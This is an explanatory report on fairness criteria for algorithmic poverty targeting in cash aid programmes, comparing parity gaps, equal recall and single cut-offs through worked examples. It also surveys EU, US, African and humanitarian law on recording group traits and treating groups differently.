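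*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates in realistic cases. But the impossibility theorem still applies when the gaps between scores and true rates are the same in every group, so scores that satisfy Spanning and have equal error rates must match the true rates more closely in some groups than in others.

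### Equal recall among the poor

The reason for equal recall is that a poor person's chance of getting help should not depend on which group they belong to. Cole proposed equal recall for tests in 1973, and machine learning researchers later called it equality of opportunity.

Equal recall and a zero gap can in principle occur together, as the example with 55% recall in both groups shows, but the combination requires an odd pattern of accuracy. When a group's gap is zero, its precision equals its recall, so precision must also be 55% in both groups. A lottery would have a precision of 45% in Group A and 20% in Group B. The model therefore has to do only slightly better than a lottery in Group A, but almost three times as well as one in Group B.

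When demographic parity gaps are zero, a model that ranks people about equally well in both groups will usually reach a larger share of the poor in the poorer group. In the two-group example, recall is 68% in the poorer group and 43% in the richer one. To equalise recall, the programme has to move places to the richer group until 21% of that group is on the list, although only 14% of it is poor. Most of these recipients are not poor, and the programme reaches about ten fewer poor people for every 1,000 inhabitants.

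Someone who cares about individuals can accept that drawback in return for giving poor people in the richer group nearly the same chance of aid as everyone else. It is harder to defend a zero gap over equal recall. Under equal recall, the poorer group could object that it has too few places, but its poor members would be no less likely to get aid than poor people elsewhere.

### One cut-off for everyone

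A programme that applies one cut-off to everyone's predicted poverty treats people with the same score alike. According to the philosopher Brian Hedden, calibration is the only common statistical criterion that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence for different groups. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a law review article, also connects equal predictive accuracy to a score that means the same thing for each group. If the scores are calibrated and the programme ranks people by their chance of being poor, one cut-off also reaches as many poor people as the model can identify.

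*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) makes a strong case against replacing a single risk cut-off with group targets. It models diabetes risk using US survey data on 18,000 adults. Earlier research suggested that screening typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. At that cut-off, doctors would screen 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of each group, the cut-off would have to fall to about 1% for White patients and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some White patients would then undergo tests likely to do them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss tests that would help them, with no particular patient gaining in return. Equalising the share of missed diabetes cases has a similar effect.

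The diabetes example does not carry over directly to aid, because screening has no fixed quota, whereas an aid place that one person loses goes to someone else. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat scarcity separately, in a simulation where a city has $10,000 for rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents, and a missed hearing can lead to jail. Black residents live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. The plan that gets the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half of the rides produces 710 extra appearances. The researchers do not consider either plan correct. In their survey of 144 Americans, 19% preferred the plan with the most appearances, the most popular option was an even split, and the average answer gave Black residents 55% of the rides.

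The two-group example has a similar trade-off. Moving from one cut-off to zero gaps lowers overall recall by 1 point but gives poor people in the richer group a much better chance of selection. The philosopher David Grant's idea of "evidentiary unfairness" helps explain why someone might accept that loss. It concerns disadvantaged people who would repay a loan but cannot prove it, because they share traits with people who would not. A poor household in a mostly well-off group has a related problem, since it looks like its neighbours to the model and, with one cut-off, its chance of help depends heavily on theirs.

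The argument for one cut-off also requires calibrated scores, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend checking calibration for each group. If a model underestimates how much poorer one group is, people with the same score in different groups are not equally likely to be poor, so one cut-off does not treat people with the same likelihood of poverty equally.

### Whose claims count

The philosopher John Broome offers a natural defence of proportional shares. In a 1990 essay, he argued that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim, in his sense, is a duty owed to a person, not just any reason to give them something. If every poor person has an equal claim to aid and nobody else has one, a group with 60% of the poor has 60% of the claims, and a zero gap gives it 60% of the places.

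The argument weakens when it moves from people to groups, because the claims belong to individuals. If Group A's places go to its non-poor members, its poor members receive nothing, even though the group's share is right. Proportional shares would satisfy claims only if recipients passed the money on to poorer members of their group, or if the programme found the poor equally well in every group. Unless one of these conditions holds, Broome's account supports equal recall more than a zero gap.

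He also argued that a lottery can be a fair way to allocate a good that cannot be divided, because it gives everyone with a claim a chance. This fits a result in Stewart (2024), *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, which examines what a criterion requires if it must hold for every possible grouping of people. Under that condition, the ratio form of base rate tracking requires everyone with the trait to have the same score and everyone without it to have a score of zero. Stewart finds this ideal less attractive than perfect prediction, because the shared score could be very low. But if the score is read as a chance of selection, the ideal describes a lottery among the poor, in which everyone's chance is necessarily low when the budget is small.

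Under other principles, some poor people have stronger claims to aid than others. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) describes a rule that ranks candidates by the strength of their claims, which may be based on need, equality, desert or efficiency, and pays from the top until the money runs out. If the ranking is by need, with the poorest first, a group with deeper poverty should get more places than its share of the poor. A parity gap measured against the ordinary poverty line would show the extra places as over-targeting.

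### Total welfare and priority to the poorest

Economists combine the size of a benefit and the priority of the person who receives it in a social welfare function. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) uses one to test parity rules. It values a place in the same way as the study of Ethiopia by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, with α instead of ρ. At α = 0, only the total gain counts. At α = 1, a place that raises a person's welfare from b to a + b is worth log(a + b) − log(b). As α grows, gains to the worst-off count for more, and at the limit only the worst-off matter. Given a fixed number of places, the best policy selects the people for whom a place is worth the most.

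Chen and colleagues compared this policy with equal selection rates in imaginary populations with a disadvantaged group. Equal rates usually corresponded to a fairly low concern for inequality, measured by α. In one case, with 60% of people selected, the policy produced equal rates at α = 0.83. At α = 1, a common standard, the best policy usually selected a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of everyone else, except in a case where selection harmed many of the group's members, as when a family cannot repay a mortgage and loses its home.

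Their model assumes that an agency always selects the people in a group who benefit most before the others, which no poverty prediction can do. It still shows that whether a correction raises welfare can depend on how poor the affected people are. In the imaginary district, moving 20 places from Group A to Group B to close the gaps meant that 9 poor people lost a payment and 7 gained one. The table gives the change in total welfare at α = 1, assuming that a payment adds $0.40 a day and that only payments to poor people count.

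| Daily consumption of poor people affected | Loss in Group A | Gain in Group B | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 in Group A, $1.60 in Group B | 9 × 0.34 = 3.0 | 7 × 0.22 = 1.6 | −1.5 |
| $1.60 in Group A, $1.00 in Group B | 9 × 0.22 = 2.0 | 7 × 0.34 = 2.4 | +0.3 |

The same 20 places reduce welfare in one case and increase it in the other, though the parity gaps are identical. In research on testing, Petersen and Novick made a similar point in 1976, arguing that group parity rules can allow the discrimination they are meant to correct. They proposed choosing the policy with the greatest expected benefit, including the social benefit of reducing disadvantage. The formal debate stopped soon afterwards and, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, left little clarity about when one definition should take precedence over another.

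### Gains and losses in homeless services

People who agree to judge an allocation by its benefits can still disagree about which group it favours. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) shows this with records of 3,375 homeless households in a US city. Each household received transitional housing for up to two years, a rented home for about six months, or an emergency shelter for a month or two. A model estimated each household's chance of not returning to homeless services within two years under each option.

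The researchers measured average improvement, which is how much better households did than they would have under their worst option, and average regret, which is how much worse they did than they would have under their best option. Whatever a household is allocated, its improvement and regret add up to the difference between its best and worst options. If that difference is larger on average in one group than in another, the two groups cannot have both equal improvement and equal regret.

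Households without children stood to gain 7 percentage points on average from getting the best option instead of the worst, compared with 4 points for households with children. The actual allocation improved outcomes for households without children by about 1.3 points more, so it favoured them by that measure. But they also fell about 1.6 points further short of their best option, so measured by regret, the allocation favoured households with children. The two measures also disagreed about which group was favoured between Black and White men, and between people with and without disabilities. These differences are only a point or two and depend on a model's estimates of how households would have fared with services they never received, but the arithmetic behind the reversal holds for any data.

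It also applies to a programme with no parity gaps. Suppose a place is worth one unit to a poor person and nothing to anyone else, and the district's programme reaches 55% of the poor in both groups.

| Per 100 people in the group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible benefit (poverty rate) | 45 | 20 |
| Benefit received | 24.75 | 11 |
| Benefit missed | 20.25 | 9 |

Group A receives more than twice as much benefit per person and also misses more than twice as much. The programme therefore appears to favour Group A if we measure the benefit people received, but to disadvantage it if we measure the benefit they missed. The parity gap supports neither conclusion, because it compares the number of places with the number of poor people and does not measure what the places achieve.

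### Goal or diagnostic

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish between following a fairness rule as a moral duty and using it as a rule of thumb that usually leads to good outcomes and should be dropped when it doesn't. A zero gap is difficult to defend as a duty, because a programme can achieve one without paying any poor person. A programme can also have a gap even though it gives every poor person the same chance of being paid. A zero gap works better as a rule of thumb, but it fails when a calibrated model already finds as many poor people as it can, or when poverty is much deeper in one group.

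Philosophers who defend group measures often treat them only as evidence of unfairness. Deborah Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness without proving it, because the ratio depends on how common the trait is as well as on how an institution weighs the two mistakes. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King also treat unequal ratios as initial evidence, but of an institution not caring equally about the groups. The parity gap depends on the same two counts, but it subtracts one from the other instead of taking their ratio.

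Seth Lazar and Jake Stone connect unequal accuracy to structural neglect. They consider a model unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without an unreasonable loss to others. The model behind Sri Lanka's poverty maps, which was trained without examples of poor urban areas, could be unfair in this sense if towns do contain poor areas that the asset index misses. A demographic parity gap could be the first sign of such neglect. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, doubts that even equal accuracy would be enough for equal justice.

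A programme also cannot eliminate gaps for every possible group at once unless its predictions are perfect, as Stewart proved for base rate tracking. For example, one poor person whom the programme misses is a group of one with a gap of −100 points. A government that aims for zero gaps must therefore choose which groups count, and any group it leaves out can still lose out.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that fairness measures are at best diagnostics and should never be constraints. For example, vendors of software that screens job applicants advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether it predicts job performance. A government could similarly present small parity gaps while its programme missed half of the poor. Narayanan also argues that disparities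 are often symptoms of broken institutions. This fits Colombia, where the programme missed almost all migrants because of paperwork, and a better formula alone would not have helped them.

The gap is a more informative diagnostic when an evaluator compares it with the gap that equal error rates would produce, rather than with zero. The original programme in the district had a false positive rate of 20% (140 of 700) and an exclusion error of 46.7% (140 of 300). The formula gives the gaps to expect if both groups had these rates.

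| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap expected with equal error rates | −10 | +6.7 |
| Actual gap | +5 | −3.3 |
| Difference, in points | +15 | −10 |

Group B has 10 points fewer places than it would have under a programme with the same overall accuracy and equal error rates for both groups, although its gap is only −3.3 points. The error rates do differ, as the programme misses 58% of poor people in Group B and 39% in Group A, and selects 10% of non-poor people in Group B and 41% in Group A. Comparing the actual gap with the one expected under equal error rates requires each group's poverty rate and the programme's overall error rates, but not each group's error rates, which are harder to measure. If a poorer group's gap is negative but matches the expected one, the cause is probably poor accuracy for everybody, and a better model would help more than a group quota.

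## Law and humanitarian rules on treating groups differently

Measuring a parity gap requires knowing who belongs to which group, and closing it may require treating the groups differently. Laws restrict both, and they also determine whether people in an under-targeted group can challenge the programme. These laws differ between the European Union, the United States and the countries where researchers ran the audits, but none of those described here uses the parity gap as a legal test.

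### Recording sensitive traits in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces, includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and health data. It covers ethnicity, religion and disability from the Togo audit, but not gender, age, marital status or number of children. Language is not on the list, although it can reveal ethnic origin. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that could reveal a sensitive trait get the same protection, so guessing ethnicity from surnames does not avoid the rule.

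The exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data include explicit consent, research and official statistics with legal safeguards, and a substantial public interest defined by law. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines detecting and correcting bias as such an interest. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the first version of this provision, Article 10(5), which covered only the providers (developers) of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems.

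The wider permission still covers only the processing of sensitive data that is strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities asked for this limit in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Commission had proposed a looser threshold, but the legislators restored the strict one, as the law firm Cooley explains. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must now show that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, avoid sharing them with other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

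Calculating the parity gap requires only counts for each group. If a survey records ethnicity, consumption and the traits used in a proxy means test, an analyst can apply the test to the survey data and get those counts without knowing anyone's name. Anonymised data would then be enough, so Article 4a would not permit the agency to add ethnicity to its register of applicants.

Phone-based targeting is harder to audit this way because someone has to match survey answers to phone records before removing the phone numbers. The ban on sharing is another obstacle, since outside researchers carried out the Togo audit. In the EU, a university team doing the same work would probably have to rely on the research exception instead.

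Article 4a permits organisations other than providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but explicitly does not require them to. An aid agency that uses another organisation's model can therefore comply without computing the gap between groups.

### When a gap counts as discrimination

The EU's main rule on ethnic discrimination outside employment is *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive. It applies to social protection and "social advantages", which would include most cash aid. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

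A ranking by predicted consumption is a neutral rule, so a gap between ethnic groups would raise the question of indirect discrimination. In court, people from the under-targeted group would first have to establish facts from which discrimination may be presumed, and national rules may allow them to use statistics. The government would then have to prove that it had not discriminated, for example by justifying its method.

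A parity gap could help at the first stage, but no fixed size makes a gap unlawful. The comparison between methods matters more at the second stage. In Togo, geographic targeting was almost as accurate as phone-based targeting but produced larger gaps between groups. An EU government that chose geographic targeting on similar figures would struggle to show that it was necessary, unless phone-based targeting cost much more or excluded people without phones.

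The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers only racial and ethnic origin. EU legislation against discrimination based on religion, disability or age applies mainly to employment, so aid recipients who bring a complaint on those grounds must usually rely on national law.

On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about a Danish law that requires municipalities to reduce public family housing in "transformation areas". These are poor neighbourhoods where more than half of the residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" for five years. Some tenants who had lost or were about to lose their leases had sued. The court's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), sets out what the Danish court has to decide.

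- It must first determine whether the criterion really rests on the ethnic origin of most residents, and whether they fare worse than residents of equally disadvantaged areas below the 50% threshold. If so, the law discriminates directly.
- If not, it must ask whether the law in practice puts certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage. More than one group can suffer that disadvantage.
- If it finds such a disadvantage, it must check whether the law pursues social cohesion consistently and proportionately, with respect for tenants' right to a home.

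The Court did not itself find that Denmark had discriminated. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026), the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had concluded that the law discriminated directly.

Under the ruling, an aid programme that picks the poorest districts uses a neutral criterion and would have to justify any ethnic gap. A programme that used a district's ethnic make-up to decide who gets aid would risk a finding of direct discrimination, for which the directive provides no general justification. The Court also compares areas of similar deprivation with each other, much as an audit does, instead of comparing each area with the national average.

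### Conditional demographic disparity

European courts have not settled on one statistical test for discrimination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that this is deliberate. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a difference matters, because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, whether it affects a minority and past injustice in the country. As a result, courts have used contradictory tests, and designers of algorithms can pick the measure that suits them. People may also never learn that an algorithm treated them worse than others.

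One proposal is to give judges the same baseline figures in every case and leave the verdict to them. The figures start from demographic disparity, which is a group's share of the people refused minus its share of the people accepted. A positive number means the group is over-represented among those refused. Conditional demographic disparity repeats the calculation among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

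The table shows Group B's disparity in the imaginary district under the original programme and under the one that has no parity gaps and reaches 55% of the poor in each group.

| People compared | Original programme: B's share of those refused | B's share of those selected | Disparity, in points | Disparity with no parity gaps, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.4% | 33.3% | +38.1 | +28.6 |
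| Poor people only | 50.0% | 31.3% | +18.8 | 0 |
| Non-poor people only | 76.8% | 35.7% | +41.1 | +35.4 |

The first row is misleading. Fewer of Group B's members are poor, so it should have more refusals. The comparison among poor people is much more useful. If a group makes up the same share of the poor people refused as of the poor people selected, its poor members are as likely to be selected as other poor people. Conditional disparity among the poor is therefore zero exactly when recall is equal across groups, so requiring it to be zero can conflict with a zero parity gap, just as requiring equal recall can.

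The choice of condition can change the result. In the programme without gaps, there is no disparity among the poor but a large one among the non-poor, because non-poor people in Group A are more likely than those in Group B to get money by mistake. A weighted average of the two rows would be about +25 points, which looks serious even though poor people in Group B are no worse off than poor people in Group A. Wachter and colleagues leave such choices to judges. For a poverty programme, the natural choice is to compare only poor people, which brings back the poverty benchmark with all its errors.

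### Group cut-offs in the European Union

Giving each ethnic group its own cut-off closes a gap between groups, but it does so by treating people with the same score differently because of their origin. That looks like direct discrimination, and the main defence is positive action. Article 5 of the Race Equality Directive lets member states keep or adopt specific measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin.

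Most case law on the limits of positive action concerns women's employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because an employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could prefer a less qualified candidate. A court might allow more for aid than for jobs. But a quota filled by predicted poverty gives places to some people who look less poor than others it refuses, without considering their individual circumstances, which resembles the rules the Court rejected.

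A second difficulty is that the under-targeted group is sometimes the better-off one. When a model misses differences inside each group (within-group blurring), poor people in the richer group lose places. A government that corrected this would move places to a group that is less disadvantaged on average, which is hard to describe as compensation.

*Test-Achats* (2011) suggests that an agency cannot justify treating groups differently solely on the ground that it is correcting a prediction. In that case, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different prices on the basis of accurate statistics. The case concerned sex and private insurance, so it does not settle the question for aid. An agency could avoid the problem by choosing, among methods of similar accuracy, the one with the smallest gaps between groups, and then applying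 a single cut-off to everyone.

### The AI Act's rules for public benefits

The AI Act's high-risk uses include systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it (Annex III, point 5(a)). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count minimum income, housing, family and unemployment benefits as essential, but not tax remission. One of the draft's examples, which also appears on the Commission's public help page *Essential Services*, is a system that assesses applications for income support and ranks them because resources are limited, which describes a quota filled by predicted poverty.

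The Act does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so it excludes a scorecard whose weights officials set by hand but covers a machine learning model trained on phone records. A proxy means test with regression weights is somewhere between the two. Poverty maps are also less clear, because they rank places and point 5(a) concerns the eligibility of individuals. The European Commission considers a tool that identifies people in need of preventive care to be outside the category only if nobody uses its results to prioritise or exclude people. By that reasoning, a map used to decide which residents get paid should probably count. A charity spending its own money would not normally be a public authority, but one that selected recipients on a ministry's behalf would be covered.

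The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems that meet certain requirements. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them, and public bodies that use these systems must assess their effect on fundamental rights. The Act prescribes no fairness measure. An agency could use the parity gap to examine the data, but it could also use equal selection rates, which would give the opposite answer for a poverty programme.

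These duties are not yet in force. The 2026 amendment moved the start for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that starts using a model before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore have until August 2030.

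The delay happened because providers lacked technical standards telling them how to meet the requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines. That month they published the first standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The Race Equality Directive and the GDPR apply in the meantime.

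The EU AI Act applies to AI systems that organisations put on the EU market or whose results they use in the EU. It would not have covered Novissi, a cash aid programme that Togo's government ran for people in Togo.

### Effects without intent in the United States

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a trait such as race) and disparate impact (a neutral rule harming one group more than another). The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restricts disparate treatment far more than disparate impact. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a test for police recruits that Black applicants failed much more often than White applicants, ruling that a disproportionate effect alone does not make a government rule unconstitutional.

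The Court had already applied similar reasoning to welfare in *Jefferson v. Hackney* (1972). Texas had too little money to meet everyone's needs in full, so it paid elderly recipients 100% of what it calculated they needed, disabled and blind recipients 95%, and families with children 75%. Most recipients in the families' programme were Black or Mexican American. The Court upheld the formula and rejected the argument that the racial difference between the programmes proved discrimination. A challenge based on a parity gap in a state's aid programme would face the same obstacle, because the gap measures an effect and does not show intent.

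Statutes can go further than the Constitution. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The statute itself covers only intentional discrimination, but for decades agency regulations under it also covered unjustified unequal effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies.

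In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the effects test that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991 still stands. Some states also have their own rules. Since 2003, Illinois has let people sue state and local governments over criteria with a discriminatory effect. But a poor family that loses out because of an unexplained racial gap in a federally funded programme now has little help from the federal government unless it can show intentional discrimination.

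The data available to measure gaps between groups differ by sector. For decades, US federal rules for food stamps required states to record the race and ethnicity of participating households. Creditors, however, generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Regulators have therefore inferred race from surnames and neighbourhoods, most prominently in the car loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

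When group membership is inferred, some people end up in the wrong group, so each measured group is a mixture and the differences between groups tend to shrink. Suppose an evaluator in the imaginary district mislabels a random 20% of each group. The people labelled as Group A are then 320 true members and 120 members of Group B. Of these 440 people, 180 are selected and 168 are poor, so the gap between the selected and poor shares is +2.7 points instead of +5. Group B's gap shrinks from −3.3 to −2.1.

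Real labelling errors are not random. Xin and colleagues compared the inferred race of North Carolina voters with the race the voters had reported, and related both to car insurance prices in the voters' postal areas. The errors varied with the area's racial make-up and wealth, and could make the measured disparities too small or too large. An aid audit that guessed ethnicity from names and places would have the same problem, particularly under geographic targeting, where place also determines who receives aid.

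### Relief funds that gave priority by race or sex

American courts have ruled on aid that favoured particular groups. The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 created a $28.6 billion fund for restaurants that had lost income in the pandemic. For the first 21 days, the government paid only businesses owned mainly by women, veterans or "socially and economically disadvantaged" people, and it presumed members of certain racial and ethnic groups to be socially disadvantaged. Antonio Vitolo, a White restaurant owner in Tennessee, sued.

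In *Vitolo v. Guzman* (May 2021), a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Vitolo, holding that he was likely to win his race and sex discrimination claims. Pending the appeal, it ordered the government to fund his application, if approved, before all later ones, regardless of the applicants' race or sex. It left the priority for veterans in place. The race priority had to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The majority held that general disparities between groups were not enough, and that the government needed specific evidence of past intentional discrimination in which it had taken part. It also pointed to neutral alternatives, such as priority for owners who had been unable to get credit or earlier relief. The test for sex is less strict, but the government failed it too. The ruling was preliminary and never became a final judgment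 on the fund.

The same Act offered "socially disadvantaged" farmers, a category defined by race and ethnicity, payments of up to 120% of their outstanding government-backed loans. In *Faust v. Vilsack* (June 2021), a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped the loan forgiveness, finding that the White farmers who sued were likely to win. Two weeks later, in *Wynn v. Vilsack*, a judge in Florida issued a nationwide preliminary injunction for similar reasons. Neither judge issued a final ruling. Congress repealed the scheme in 2022 and replaced it with money for borrowers in financial distress and for farmers who had suffered discrimination in government lending.

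Two later decisions were final. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. In *Nuziard v. Minority Business Development Agency* (2024), a federal judge in Texas held that the agency could not use applicants' race to presume they were disadvantaged, and barred it from using race to decide who qualifies for its services.

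None of these courts considered a prediction model or a parity gap, but their reasoning makes racial cut-offs in a government aid programme very hard to defend. The government would be classifying people by race, and its evidence would be a statistical difference of the kind that the court in *Vitolo* treated as insufficient. In employment, but not in aid, Congress has banned such cut-offs directly. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

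Courts give governments more room to distinguish by other traits. Governments generally need only a rational reason to distinguish by age or disability, so a separate quota for disabled people would be easier to defend than one for an ethnic group. Governments can also consider gaps between groups when they design a programme. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had broken the law by discarding a firefighters' exam because of its racial results, but said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone. By analogy, an agency is on safer legal ground if it compares methods before it ranks anybody. The extent of this freedom is disputed, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that some legal scholars think certain forms of algorithmic decision-making already conflict with constitutional protections for racial and ethnic groups.

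### Togo, Nigeria and other audited countries

When Novissi began paying people in 2020, Article 11 of Togo's constitution prohibited favouring or disadvantaging anyone because of family, ethnic or regional origin, economic or social situation, or political or religious convictions. Togo replaced that constitution in 2024. Read literally, the article ruled out a quota favouring an ethnic group. Its mention of regional origin raises a question about Novissi's rural phase, which was limited to the 100 poorest cantons. The government could answer that it chose cantons by poverty, and that where people live is different from where they come from. The article also made men and women equal before the law, although Novissi's first phase paid women more.

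Togo passed a data protection law in October 2019. It follows a 2010 act of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, which prohibits processing data that reveal racial, ethnic or regional origin, religion or health. Exceptions include written consent and public-interest purposes such as statistics. The Togo audit took ethnicity, religion and disability from a national household survey, which is the easiest way to get these data under such a law because the programme never has to ask applicants for them.

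Nigeria's 1999 constitution is more explicit about effects. Section 42 forbids the government to disadvantage or favour citizens because of their community, ethnic group, place of origin, sex, religion or political opinion. The ban covers both the wording of a law or official action and its "practical application", and a claimant from an under-targeted language group might rely on that phrase. But the section applies only when the government acts "by reason only" of the trait, and a government that uses a ward map ranking areas by wealth has another reason. The Igbo shortfall that Smythe and Blumenstock measured would therefore be weak evidence of a violation. A quota to remove the shortfall would be easier to challenge, because it would openly favour people by ethnic group.

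The "federal character" principle in Nigeria's constitution requires the make-up of government to reflect the country's diversity. It applies to public office and does not give any group a share of aid.

The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 classes data on ethnic origin, religious belief and health status as sensitive. An organisation may process such data with consent or on certain other grounds, including a substantial public interest or statistical research that has a basis in law. A separate act, in effect since 2019, forbids discrimination against people with disabilities, a group the Nigerian audit did not examine.

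The other two audited countries, Colombia and Bangladesh, give governments more freedom to favour groups. Article 13 of Colombia's constitution requires the state to adopt measures for groups that suffer discrimination or marginalisation. Article 28 of Bangladesh's 1972 constitution bans discrimination by religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth, but lets the state make special provision for women, children and "backward" sections of the population. A quota for poor Indigenous families or for widows would therefore have a firmer legal basis in these countries than an ethnic quota would in Togo or Nigeria.

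### Aid according to need alone

The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, adopted in 1965, define impartiality as not discriminating by nationality, race, religious beliefs, class or political opinions. The movement relieves people's suffering "guided solely by their needs" and gives priority to the most urgent cases. In 1991, UN General Assembly resolution 46/182 made impartiality one of the principles that humanitarian assistance must follow. These texts guide relief work and do not bind a government that runs its own cash transfers in peacetime, although the Togo evaluation presented Novissi as humanitarian aid.

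The principle of allocating aid by need supports comparing selection with poverty rates. If an agency chose purely by need and had as many places as there were people in need, each group's share of places would match its share of the poor, and every parity gap would be zero. The Code of Conduct that the Red Cross movement and several aid organisations drew up in 1994 says that aid priorities depend on need alone. It also includes a commitment to make aid proportionate to the suffering it is meant to relieve. To check whether its aid is proportionate, an agency has to compare what different groups receive with what they need.

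Group quotas fit these rules less well, because individuals, rather than groups, are in need. Quotas give some people's places to others who look less poor, and those who lose their places could fairly say the agency turned them down because of their group.

Yet an agency that ranks people by predicted poverty does not observe need either. If the model underestimates the difference in poverty between two groups, people at the cut-off are more likely to be poor in the poorer group. Impartiality can then justify separate cut-offs, because they would follow need more closely than a single one. If the model misses only differences within the groups, people at the cut-off are equally likely to be poor in both. Impartiality cannot justify separate cut-offs in that case, even though there is still a parity gap, because they would favour some people only for their group.

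Humanitarian law allows some groups to be given priority. The Geneva Conventions prohibit "adverse" distinctions, which leaves room for favourable ones that reflect greater need. Article 70 of the first Additional Protocol of 1977 gives children, expectant mothers and nursing mothers priority when relief goods are distributed in wartime. Nearly all members of these groups share a need, such as extra food in pregnancy. Ethnicity and religion do not indicate a need in this way, and the Red Cross principles state that aid must not depend on race or religious beliefs.

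Recording traits such as ethnicity can also be dangerous. In Rwanda in 1994, identity cards that stated their holders' ethnicity helped killers pick out Tutsi victims. An agency working in a conflict therefore has a reason beyond data protection law to measure gaps between ethnic groups through an anonymous survey and keep ethnicity off its list of recipients. It can then learn that a group is under-targeted, but it cannot apply a separate cut-off to that group's members because it does not know who they are.
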